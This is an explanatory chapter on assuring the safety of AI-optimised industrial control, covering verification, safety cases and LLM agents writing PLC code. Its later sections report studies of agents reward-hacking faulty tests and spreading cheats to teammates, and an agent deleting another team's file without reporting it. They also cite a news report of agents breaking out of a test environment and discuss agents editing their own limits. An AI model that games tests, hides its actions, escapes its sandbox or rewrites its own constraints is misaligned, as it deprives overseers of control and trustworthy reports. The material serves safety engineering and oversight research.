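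The best argument for outer layers is that they are easier to specify. Nobody can list everything that matters about running a chemical plant, but a competent team can say that the pressure must stay below 10 bar. That limit also still applies when prices change or when the AI is retrained or replaced.

One reply is that these layers were designed for occasional failures, like the mistake Agrell's ship makes, which presumably would not happen on most voyages. A controller that earns more at B chooses B constantly, which places a steady demand on the layer that its designers may never have allowed for. Agrell's advice to ask what can go wrong in a specific use would uncover this if the team also considered the demand rate.

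The AI must also be unable to change the safety layer. The AI in Marklund and colleagues' hypothetical power grid could loosen the shutdown thresholds only because it had permission to edit them. A plant can prevent this by keeping the shutdown settings on equipment that the AI cannot write to, and by requiring an independent engineer to approve any change.

Owners may also use the extra safety to justify raising production. With the Simplex handover, the reactor at setting B has 0.0002 ruptures a year, well within the limit, and a manager could reasonably decide that it can produce more. Suppose the engineers add a setting C that earns still more and causes two excursions a year. The controller will choose C as soon as it is available. Even if the handover works as well as before, the rupture rate will then be about $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.005 = 0.001$ a year, twice the limit.

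## What can testing, verification and a safety case prove?

The reactor's shutdown system gives enough protection only if the controller causes few excursions, so the owners need evidence about the excursion rate before the controller takes over. Engineers collect this evidence through tests and mathematical proofs, and can then present it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

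The value of the evidence depends on what the engineers check the controller against. Suppose the specification requires the controller to maximise earnings minus €1 million per excursion. A verification team could prove that the controller always selects the setting with the higher score. The proof would be sound, but the controller would select setting B, and the vessel would rupture at four times the tolerable rate. The controller would fail a check against the limit of 0.1 excursions a year.

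Verification can therefore expose a wrong objective only if the team has a requirement that somebody derived separately from the objective.

### What each method establishes

| Method | What it can establish | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How often excursions occur in the simulated plant | The simulator is accurate, including near accidents |
| Scenario tests | How the controller behaves in chosen situations | The list includes the situations that matter |
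| Model checking | The probability of an event in a mathematical model | The model matches the plant |
| Neural-network verification | That a network's output stays within bounds for every input in a range | Those bounds keep the plant safe |

Scenario tests help because an average score can hide poor performance in rare situations. The National Academies describe a promising approach in which developers list the situations a system will meet and set an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where an error would do more harm.

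A model checker calculates a probability from a model instead of counting events in test runs. In a simple model of the reactor at setting B, a cooling pump slows 0.4 times a year, and each slow pump causes an excursion unless the controller switches to A. If the controller switches with probability $q$, the model gives $0.4(1-q)$ excursions a year, so the controller meets the limit when $q$ is at least 0.75. The calculation is exact, but it leaves out excursions with any other cause, such as a blocked valve.

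Neural-network verification covers inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose a tiny network selects B whenever $z$ is positive, where $p$ is the pressure in bar and

$$z = 1 - 4\max(0,\ p - 9)$$

At any pressure of 9.5 bar or more, the second term is at least 2, so $z$ is at most −1 and the network selects A. This proof covers infinitely many pressures, but it does not show that switching at 9.5 bar is early enough to keep the pressure below the shutdown level.

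For large image-processing networks, the National Academies report that such proofs scale poorly and cover only narrow kinds of change, such as small alterations to the pixels. Even the property to be proved is hard to write down, because nobody knows how to specify in terms of pixels that an image contains a car. A reactor controller may be easier to verify because its inputs are a few physical quantities.

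### Thirty years without an excursion

The most direct evidence is a long run without an excursion. If excursions strike at random at a rate of $r$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-rT}$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $r$, engineers need a run so long that a plant at that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

$$e^{-rT} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

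Showing that the rate is below the limit of 0.1 excursions a year takes 30 years of testing without an excursion, or about 47 years in total if one occurs. For the limit of 0.0005 ruptures a year, it takes 6,000 years without a rupture.

A good controller can also fail such a test by chance. One that always runs the reactor at A causes an average of 0.02 excursions a year, so it has a 45% chance of at least one excursion in 30 years.

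Ten identical reactors could complete the test in three years, provided they run the same controller in similar conditions. A simulator running 1,000 times faster than the plant can cover the full thirty years (240,000 running hours) in ten days. A hundred computers running the simulator could cover 3,000 years in the same time.

But extra simulation reduces only the statistical error. If the simulator underestimated excursions by a factor of ten, 3,000 simulated years at B would produce about 120 of them, and the engineers would be almost certain that the controller met the limit.

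Scenario tests can shorten the work on the real plant. In the simple model above, the controller meets the limit if it misses no more than one slow pump in four. If engineers deliberately slow the pump 11 times and the controller switches to A each time, they can be 95% confident that its miss rate is that low, because a controller that missed one in four would pass all 11 tests only about 4% of the time. The tests have to vary, because a controller may respond identically to 11 identical slowdowns. The result also depends on slow pumps causing all the excursions and on a pump slowing only 0.4 times a year.

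A controller whose objective favours B even with a slow pump would fail the first of these tests. A wrong objective tends to produce the same bad choice every time, so a single test can reveal it if somebody thinks of the right situation, which would otherwise take years to arise.

### Testing against requirements instead of the reward

Researchers at the University of York have developed AMLAS-RL, a method for assuring components trained by reinforcement learning. A separate team tests the trained system against safety requirements, without relying on the reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle.

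The vehicle has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones, which represent hazards such as radiation that could damage the goods. It steers by 48 range readings and has 250 units of energy, using one per time step. A collision ends the mission.

| Stage | Work | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the system and its surroundings, and allocate safety requirements to the learned component | The team sets three requirements, one of them based on a HAZOP study |
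| 2. Safety requirements | Translate these into terms that developers can use | No change, because the component controls the whole vehicle |
| 3. Data management | Plan the training, the internal tests and the independent verification | 500 training episodes with objects placed at random |
| 4. Model learning | Write the reward function, train the system and test it | The vehicle passes the internal tests |
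| 5. Verification | A separate team tests the system, using a plan the developers have not seen | The vehicle fails when it starts near the obstacle |
| 6. Deployment | Test the complete system and log dangerous behaviour | Not reached |

The vehicle must reach the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10% of missions. The verification team ran 500 trials with random starting positions and 250 with the vehicle starting 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. They used another 5,000 trials to estimate the probabilities in a mathematical model, which they analysed with a model checker.

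| | Required | Internal tests | General verification | Starting near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in the general tests but missed two of them when it started near the obstacle. The random starting positions in the general tests had presumably put it there too rarely for the weakness to affect the averages. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3 to revise the plans.

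The success rates are too close to 60% to support firm conclusions. With 1,000 internal trials, a result of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 63%. Even the 5,000 trials behind the model do not show with 95% confidence that the vehicle succeeds in at least 60% of missions. The shortfall near the obstacle could also be chance, since 57.6% of 250 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 64%. Time in unsafe zones rose by half, which is a more convincing sign of trouble, although Imrie and colleagues do not report how much it varied between missions.

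The tests also measured the average time in unsafe zones, while the requirement limits the time on each mission. If the vehicle spent 50 steps in unsafe zones on a quarter of its missions and 4 steps on the rest, the average would be 15.5 steps. The vehicle would then appear to meet the requirement while breaking it on one mission in four.

A requirement can be missing altogether. In the general tests, about a third of missions ended in neither success nor collision, apparently because the vehicle ran out of energy. If the unsafe zones were radioactive, somebody might have to fetch a stranded vehicle from one of them. The three requirements do not cover the danger to that person, so the verification team had no criterion for testing it.

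Imrie and colleagues propose checking for reward hacking at several stages. If it appears during training, the safety requirements may have been too vague to guide the reward function. During deployment, the team would watch for behaviour such as always driving in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how the vehicle carries its load. Imrie and Stefanakos (2025) describe a related York project on a more hazardous job, using reinforcement learning to control a robot arm inside contaminated gloveboxes at nuclear sites.

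### A reward with the wrong sign

The AMLAS-RL preprint contains some apparent slips that show how easily people can miss an error in an objective. It gives the reward at each step as progress towards the goal minus a cost:

$$R_t = r_t - c_t$$

The printed cost is −0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and −10 for a collision. The printed formula subtracts this cost from the score, and subtracting a negative number adds to it, so the vehicle gains 10 points when it hits the obstacle. The best-scoring policy would be to crash unless the whole trip to the goal earned more than that.

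The formulas for the model checker are also reversed. In the preprint's numbering of the vehicle's possible situations, 2 is a collision and 3 is reaching the goal. The formula meant to require success in at least 60% of missions uses 2, and the one meant to limit collisions to 10% uses 3. As printed, the formulas require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions and reach its goal in at most 10%.

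The mistakes are probably in the text, not the software. The vehicle reached the goal six times in ten, which would be unlikely if it had been trained to seek collisions. Imrie and colleagues posted the preprint on 8 July 2025 and do not appear to have posted a corrected version.

If both mistakes had been in the software, they would have matched, and a vehicle that crashed in 70% of missions and arrived in 5% would have earned a high score and passed both formal checks. The ordinary trials would have exposed the problem because the team simply counted collisions in them.

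A designer who knows that a term in the objective is meant to discourage crashes may read it that way even if its sign is wrong. This is a good reason for somebody else to review the objective before training starts. The reviewer can calculate the score for a crash and for a safe trip by hand, as Knox and colleagues did for driving. Applying the guide word "reverse" to each term would prompt the same check.

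### Intended and specified behaviour

Independent tests still depend on written requirements, which can differ from what people want. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) calls the difference between intended and specified behaviour the "semantic gap" and gives three causes: surroundings too complex and changeable to describe in full, a system that is itself complex and unpredictable, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. For example, a human driver will cross a solid line to get around an obstacle, but somebody has to decide in advance whether an automated car may do so.

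When developers cannot write the rules for a system, they can train it on examples or rewards instead. Burton and colleagues argue that this does not close the gap, because the developers must still demonstrate that the system learned the behaviour they wanted, which requires some other description of that behaviour.

The remedies they found in use narrow the gap by limiting what the system has to do. Developers restrict a car to mapped districts or certain stretches of highway, give machine learning only well-defined tasks, or keep a person in charge. Each remedy gives up some of the system's benefit, as removing setting B from the reactor's options would.

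In 2019, Burton and colleagues saw no consensus on how to structure a convincing safety case for highly automated driving. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) still describes gaps between the assurance available for autonomous AI systems and for conventional safety-critical systems. It suggests that combining extensions to existing methods may narrow those gaps.

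### How a safety case is built

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control among the fields whose rules call for safety cases. Engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation.

| Element | Meaning | In the reactor example |
|---|---|---|
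| Goal | A claim | The vessel ruptures at most 0.0005 times a year |
| Strategy | How to break the claim into smaller ones | Argue separately about excursions and about the shutdown |
| Justification | Why the strategy is suitable | A rupture needs both an excursion and a failed shutdown |
| Context | The conditions in which the claim applies | Approved feedstocks, and only settings A and B |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes as true | No single fault causes an excursion and disables the shutdown |
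| Solution | Evidence | Records of shutdown tests |

The engineers keep dividing claims until evidence can support each one directly. A reader can then trace any claim to its evidence and see how a false assumption would affect the argument.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), sets out a method for building a safety case for machine learning. Developers fill in a template argument with their own evidence at each of six stages. The process produces 34 pieces of documentation, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a component that detects pedestrians for automatic emergency braking. The original AMLAS is aimed mainly at supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, so it needed adapting for systems that learn from rewards.

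Each time engineers translate a requirement into another form, they can leave part of it out. In one AMLAS example, a car must identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. Hawkins and colleagues translate this into a requirement that any box the software draws around a person be no more than 10% larger than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. A detector that misses a pedestrian draws no box, so it doesn't break this requirement. In a real project, somebody would have to notice this and add a separate requirement on missed pedestrians.

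An AMLAS safety case also assumes that the safety requirements given to the learned component are correct. Hawkins and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in the template and leave the evidence for it to the safety case for the whole system. This is a reasonable division of work, but a company that prepared only the AMLAS part would have no argument that its requirements were correct. York publishes separate guidance for the whole system in Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*.

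### An argument that the objective is adequate

None of these templates contains a ready-made argument that the objective is adequate. The sketch below shows what such an argument might look like for the reactor, with a penalty of €5 million per excursion.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Every serious loss has a term in the objective or a separate limit | Lists of losses from two teams that worked independently | A neighbour or insurer names a loss that both teams missed |
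| The objective ranks outcomes as the affected people would | Scores calculated by hand for pairs of outcomes | The objective prefers an outcome that people agree is worse |
| The ranking holds in all permitted conditions | Break-even calculations for prices and settings | A plausible price at which B scores higher |
| Stronger optimisation does not reveal a loophole | Longer training and larger networks, with a review of the best-scoring runs | A high score that nobody can explain |
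| The trained controller meets the limit on excursions | Independent tests in simulation and on the plant | More than 0.1 excursions a year |
| Staff will find a mistake in time | Alarm counts, and a named person who can withdraw a setting | Nobody acts when the count rises |

The objective passes the second check, since A scores €7.9 million and B scores €7.6 million. On the third, B becomes the better-scoring setting once the extra profit exceeds the penalty on the extra excursions. If earnings at both settings rise by a fraction $g$, that happens when

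$$1.6(1+g) > 5 \times 0.38 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g > 0.19$$

The objective is therefore adequate only while earnings stay less than about 19% above today's. The engineers could state this condition as context in the safety case and have the plant return to a fixed setting A when earnings approach that level. They could also replace the penalty with a limit on excursions, which would remove the dependence on price.

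The first claim, that the list of losses is complete, is the hardest to support because testing cannot show it. The best available evidence is that competent people with different interests looked for omissions and found none. This is weaker than the evidence that the shutdown works, because staff can test the shutdown at any time.

### Do safety cases encourage people to see what they expect?

A common criticism of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. The people who write them set out to show that a system is safe, so they look for evidence that supports the claim and may stop when they have enough. The best-known example is the safety case for a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An independent review found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, and that a widespread belief that the aircraft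 was safe anyway had undermined the work on it.

The reactor's engineers could make the same mistake even if all their evidence were true. To defend a penalty of €1 million, they could cite accounts showing that a shutdown costs about that much, a full year at setting B without an excursion, and thousands of clean runs in simulation. A colleague assigned to show that the plant was unsafe would see within minutes that 0.4 excursions a year exceeds the limit of 0.1.

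Defenders reply that people have this bias whether or not they write a safety case, and that a written argument at least lets a reviewer who doubts the plant is safe challenge its assumptions. Companies can also appoint somebody to argue the opposite case, as in the example above. Such challenges help only if the reviewer has enough time, knowledge and independence, and if the company is prepared to delay a profitable project when the reviewer is right.

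Template arguments save effort and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing one where it does not fit can be dangerous. An argument written for a perception system, for example, might show in detail that the training data was suitable but contain nothing about the reward. With 34 documents to complete, a team could also mistake finishing the paperwork for making the system safe.

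Safety cases, like hazard analyses, go out of date. If engineers retrain a controller, the 30-year test would strictly have to start again. Burton and colleagues expect developers of automated cars to keep amending the specification after the cars are in use, so the safety case would have to change too.

These replies give good reason to write a safety case, but little reason to rely on one that has not been independently challenged. When the objective is wrong, the quality of the challenge probably matters more than the notation, because the decisive question is often one that the people who wrote the case did not think to ask.

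### The gap that the National Academies found

The National Academies reviewed machine learning in safety-critical systems as of the end of 2024 and concluded that learned components fell short of the standards such systems require. The best image classifier they cite had an error rate of 3.0% on a standard test, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of one in a billion. Demonstrating that rate through testing would take about 3 billion tests without a failure.

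The comparison is rough because it sets a single component against a complete system, and because the test contains harder images than many industrial cameras will capture. The National Academies expect engineers to close the gap through system design, for example by adding radar and lidar to a camera. If each sensor missed 3% of objects and their errors were independent, six sensors together would miss fewer than one object in a billion. But fog or an oddly shaped obstacle can make several sensors fail at once, so the real miss rate would be much higher.

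They trace the shortfall partly to training methods that accept errors in rare situations in return for better results in common ones. They add that engineers cannot check before deployment whether the training data varied in all the ways that the real world will. Their research agenda includes verification methods that scale to larger networks and performance measures designed for particular tasks, since general ones are often not enough to evaluate safety.

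Most of these findings concern systems that assess their situation incorrectly, and the proposed remedies would do less for a system that assesses it correctly but pursues the wrong objective. The recommendation that carries over best is the National Academies' organisational advice that the people who verify a system should be separate from those who specify and build it, and should write their own requirements for the test data. For the reactor, the verification team would take the limit on ruptures, work out for themselves how many excursions the plant can tolerate, and only then see the penalty.

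## What changes when general-purpose AI models write or run control systems?

The reactor's verification team can check a €1 million penalty because it is a number in a formula. If the owners replaced the controller with a general-purpose AI model, the team would have no such formula to check. Companies can also use large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and follow written instructions, to write control software or advise operators. An agent is a model with tools that let it read files, run programs and act over many steps.

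### Where an agent's objective comes from

An agent's working objective comes from three sources, which different people control.

| Source | Who controls it | In the reactor example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The AI company | Rewards for completing tasks and for answers that people liked |
| Instructions | The plant's engineers | "Raise earnings, and keep excursions below 0.1 a year" |
| Success test | Whoever accepts the work | A monthly report on earnings |

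The instructions include the right limit, but the monthly report covers only earnings. Engineers could calculate the break-even penalty for the conventional controller but not for the agent, because nobody wrote down how it should weigh the instruction against the report. They can only test what the agent does, and those tests may no longer apply when the AI company releases a new version.

A small change in the wording of an AI agent's instructions can have a large effect on how often it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. All agents were told not to trick the test and to report any task they couldn't complete. When agents were also told, in one extra sentence, that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that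 sentence, 4 of 68 cheated, although those agents also believed they were part of a team.

But an agent can also object, which a conventional optimiser can't. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate had cheated and got the work accepted. A model that behaved this way at the reactor might point out that the monthly report leaves out excursions.

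### How well models write control code

Most factory equipment runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that read sensors, run a program and update their outputs in a repeating cycle called a scan. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 301 PLC programming tasks and compared each program's outputs with those of a hidden reference program after every scan. About 84% of the programs compiled, meaning they could be translated into a form a machine can run, but only 72% behaved correctly. When the models wrote code directly, they succeeded on 87% of the tasks with the shortest reference programs and 49% of those with the longest.

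Some errors were temporary. One program gave wrong outputs for two scans before a reset hid the mistake. Checking only the final outputs would have missed 98 of the 157 failures sampled. An error lasting two scans could release a latch, though it would barely affect a heater.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected model-written programs to simulated machines that move parts or handle workpieces. Easy tasks involved one basic function, medium tasks involved several functions of one job, and hard tasks involved separate jobs that shared equipment. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

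| Difficulty | Completed the task | Broke a safety rule: moving machinery | Broke a safety rule: handling workpieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 84% | 2% | 0% |
| Medium | 84% | 7% | 2% |
| Hard | 25% | 65% | 32% |

Kim and colleagues illustrate one kind of failure with a program that closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes too slowly, the lift rises without the workpiece. The program sends the right commands in the right order but never checks that the gripper is holding anything.

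These results probably understate what companies can achieve now, because GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model and, for the results in the table, it had a single attempt at each program, without tools or feedback. But feedback doesn't guarantee an improvement. Kim and colleagues also adapted four methods that check and revise the code, and none consistently did better in the simulated plant.

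Chen and colleagues had more success with a method that generates several programs, repairs the ones that don't compile and chooses among them using tests that a model has written separately. The share of correct programs rose from 75% to 83%. This could save an engineer a lot of time on a first draft, but about one program in six would still be wrong.

Neither study measured cheating, and most of the failures look like ordinary mistakes. They matter here because a company that accepts code once it compiles or passes a few checks is using a proxy for safe operation.

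### How standards grade development tools

Engineers have long used software tools to write software, and a faulty tool can introduce a fault into a safety system. IEC 61508 sorts these tools into three classes according to how their errors could affect the finished system.

| Class | What an error in the tool could do | Usual example | Similar work by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing directly to the running software | A text editor | Correcting the spelling in a manual |
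| T2 | Leave a fault undetected, but not create one | A testing tool | Writing tests |
| T3 | Put a fault into the running software | A compiler | Writing control code |

For classes T2 and T3, the standard requires documentation that defines what the tool does, and an assessment of how it could fail and how far engineers rely on it. Class T3 tools also need evidence that they behave as documented, or other measures to control their errors. Engineers can collect such evidence for a compiler by running a fixed version on thousands of known programs. A language model is much harder to qualify because it may produce different code for the same request, and no document defines the correct output.

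ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, classifies a tool by whether a malfunction could introduce or miss an error that matters for safety and, if so, how likely somebody is to prevent or detect that error. This puts the tool at one of three levels of required confidence, and a tool at the lowest level needs no qualification. For the other two levels, the recommended qualification methods depend on how dangerous the vehicle function is. A carmaker can therefore use an unreliable tool if later checks are good enough to catch its mistakes.

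A company can reasonably use a language model's code without proving that the model writes correct code, as long as the company reviews and tests the code as thoroughly as it would a new employee's. This argument fails if the same model also writes the tests.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs and 20 contain an error (these figures are invented). If an independent engineer's tests catch 90% of the errors, two faulty programs get through. Now suppose the model also writes the tests, and ten of the 20 errors come from misreading the requirement. Tests based on the same misreading catch none of those ten. If the model's tests catch 90% of the other ten, 11 faulty programs get through instead of two.

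Kim and colleagues found a real case in one of the four methods, which has a model write both a program and the properties to check it against. The program had to pass a workpiece to a receiving device. The code and the properties both required the receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece before the first device let go. The program passed its checks, but the machine waited forever because the receiver could confirm only after the first device let go.

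Writing the tests in a separate session, as Chen and colleagues did, prevents the model from copying them from the code, but the model may still misinterpret an ambiguous sentence the same way both times. Using a different model to write the tests helps only if the two models make different mistakes. For a safety function, somebody who knows the equipment should write at least the tests that decide acceptance, and the model that writes the code should not have access to them.

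### Hazard analyses written by a model

A language model could also draft a hazard analysis. It could apply eight guide words to ten terms of an objective in minutes and repeat this after every update, which few human teams would have time to do. It may also draw on accidents in other industries that the team has never heard of.

But a team's managers can easily accept such a document just because every cell of its table is filled in. The model can fill the table with plausible causes, such as sticking gauges and jammed valves, without ever calculating the effect of a €1 million penalty.

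IEC 61508's tool classes don't fit AI models that draft hazard analyses well. Class T1, which requires the fewest checks, includes tools that support requirements or design work without generating code, so a company could put such a model there. Yet if the model overlooks a hazard, the engineers may never write a requirement to control it.

### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary computer tasks. It reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures for Claude and Grok below come from a Ukrainian news report on the results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

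| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate also appears in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which gives the example of an agent asked to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The request had left out the other team's needs, just as an industrial objective can leave out a safety margin.

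Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most in these tests, but it also had the highest success rate of six models on Kim and colleagues' easy control tasks, at 96% for moving machinery and 100% for handling workpieces. A company that chose a model only for its programming results could get one that often cheats when it has the chance.

Cheating also spreads between agents that share their work. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better when the system had not labelled the cheat as accepted. In one such test, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

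In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta also found that cheating can spread through shared code and written plans. They report that review by a separate agent reduced the number of cheats that got through, but that reviewers could also reject honest solutions.

The two studies differ on which models are most likely to copy cheats. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%. Vaid found that several other OpenAI models copied cheats readily and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The studies tested different model versions and kinds of cheating, so a buyer can infer little about the next version of a model from a good result for the current one.

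In a smaller test, reported in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's coding agent on it 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the cheat. On an industrial project, a bad test that one engineer had approved could remain in place through many rounds of work by an agent that does not itself cheat.

None of these tasks were industrial. Vaid and the Meta team used programming problems, and an agent at a chemical plant would have different tools, instructions and opportunities. The rates could be lower there because engineers may check the work more carefully, or higher because they may have no quick way to test whether the work is safe. Detection is also imperfect. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treats the resulting counts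 as lower bounds.

The results show that a clear written rule is not enough for every model. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. In a plant, these could be the verification team's own tests, provided the results don't reveal the answers to the next agent.

### Advising operators and changing settings

Even an agent that only gives advice can affect safety. Koelemij points out that advice can change how operators interpret alarms and which maintenance they do first. Suppose an agent at the reactor recommends servicing the cooling pumps less often to save money, and the pumps then slow down six times as often. If slow pumps cause all the excursions, the excursion rate at setting A rises from 0.02 to 0.12 a year, which is above the limit of 0.1 even though nobody has changed the reactor's settings.

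Operators will also miss some bad advice. If an agent proposes 20 changes a day and one in 1,000 would cause an excursion, it will make about seven dangerous proposals a year. If operators stop 83% of them, as the intensive-care doctors did with unsafe treatment recommendations, they will still approve more than one a year. Operators who have approved thousands of good proposals may stop fewer.

Nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, have published voluntary advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, partly because a model can produce a plausible but false answer. The agencies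 also expect AI to bring benefits, including better decisions, less downtime and lower maintenance costs.

According to CISA, companies typically use language models on their business networks, sometimes with data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models run closer to the equipment. It prefers designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI a permanent way in. Much of its other advice would also limit the damage from a wrong objective:

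- Keep a person involved when AI actively controls equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.
- Set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.
- Test the AI away from the working plant first, and log its decisions under an identity of its own.
- Make sure that operators keep the skills to run the plant without it.

The logs would help engineers find out afterwards why an agent chose setting B, although a model's explanation of its own choice may be wrong. The guidance mainly covers unreliable outputs, security and oversight, so a company that followed it would still need to compare the agent's behaviour with the limit on excursions.

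Permissions matter more for an agent than for a conventional optimiser. If engineers remove setting B from an optimiser's options, the optimiser cannot restore it. An agent that can edit the control program could add B again, or change how the program counts excursions. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. An instruction to stay within certain settings is therefore a weak safeguard unless separate equipment enforces it.

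Koelemij argues that an autonomous system should never be both the optimiser and the protector. The same reasoning applies to using language models to write a reactor's control code and to run the reactor. The agents doing these two jobs need different permissions, and neither should be able to approve its own changes. If a company gave both jobs to one agent for convenience, that agent could rewrite the limits on its own behaviour.
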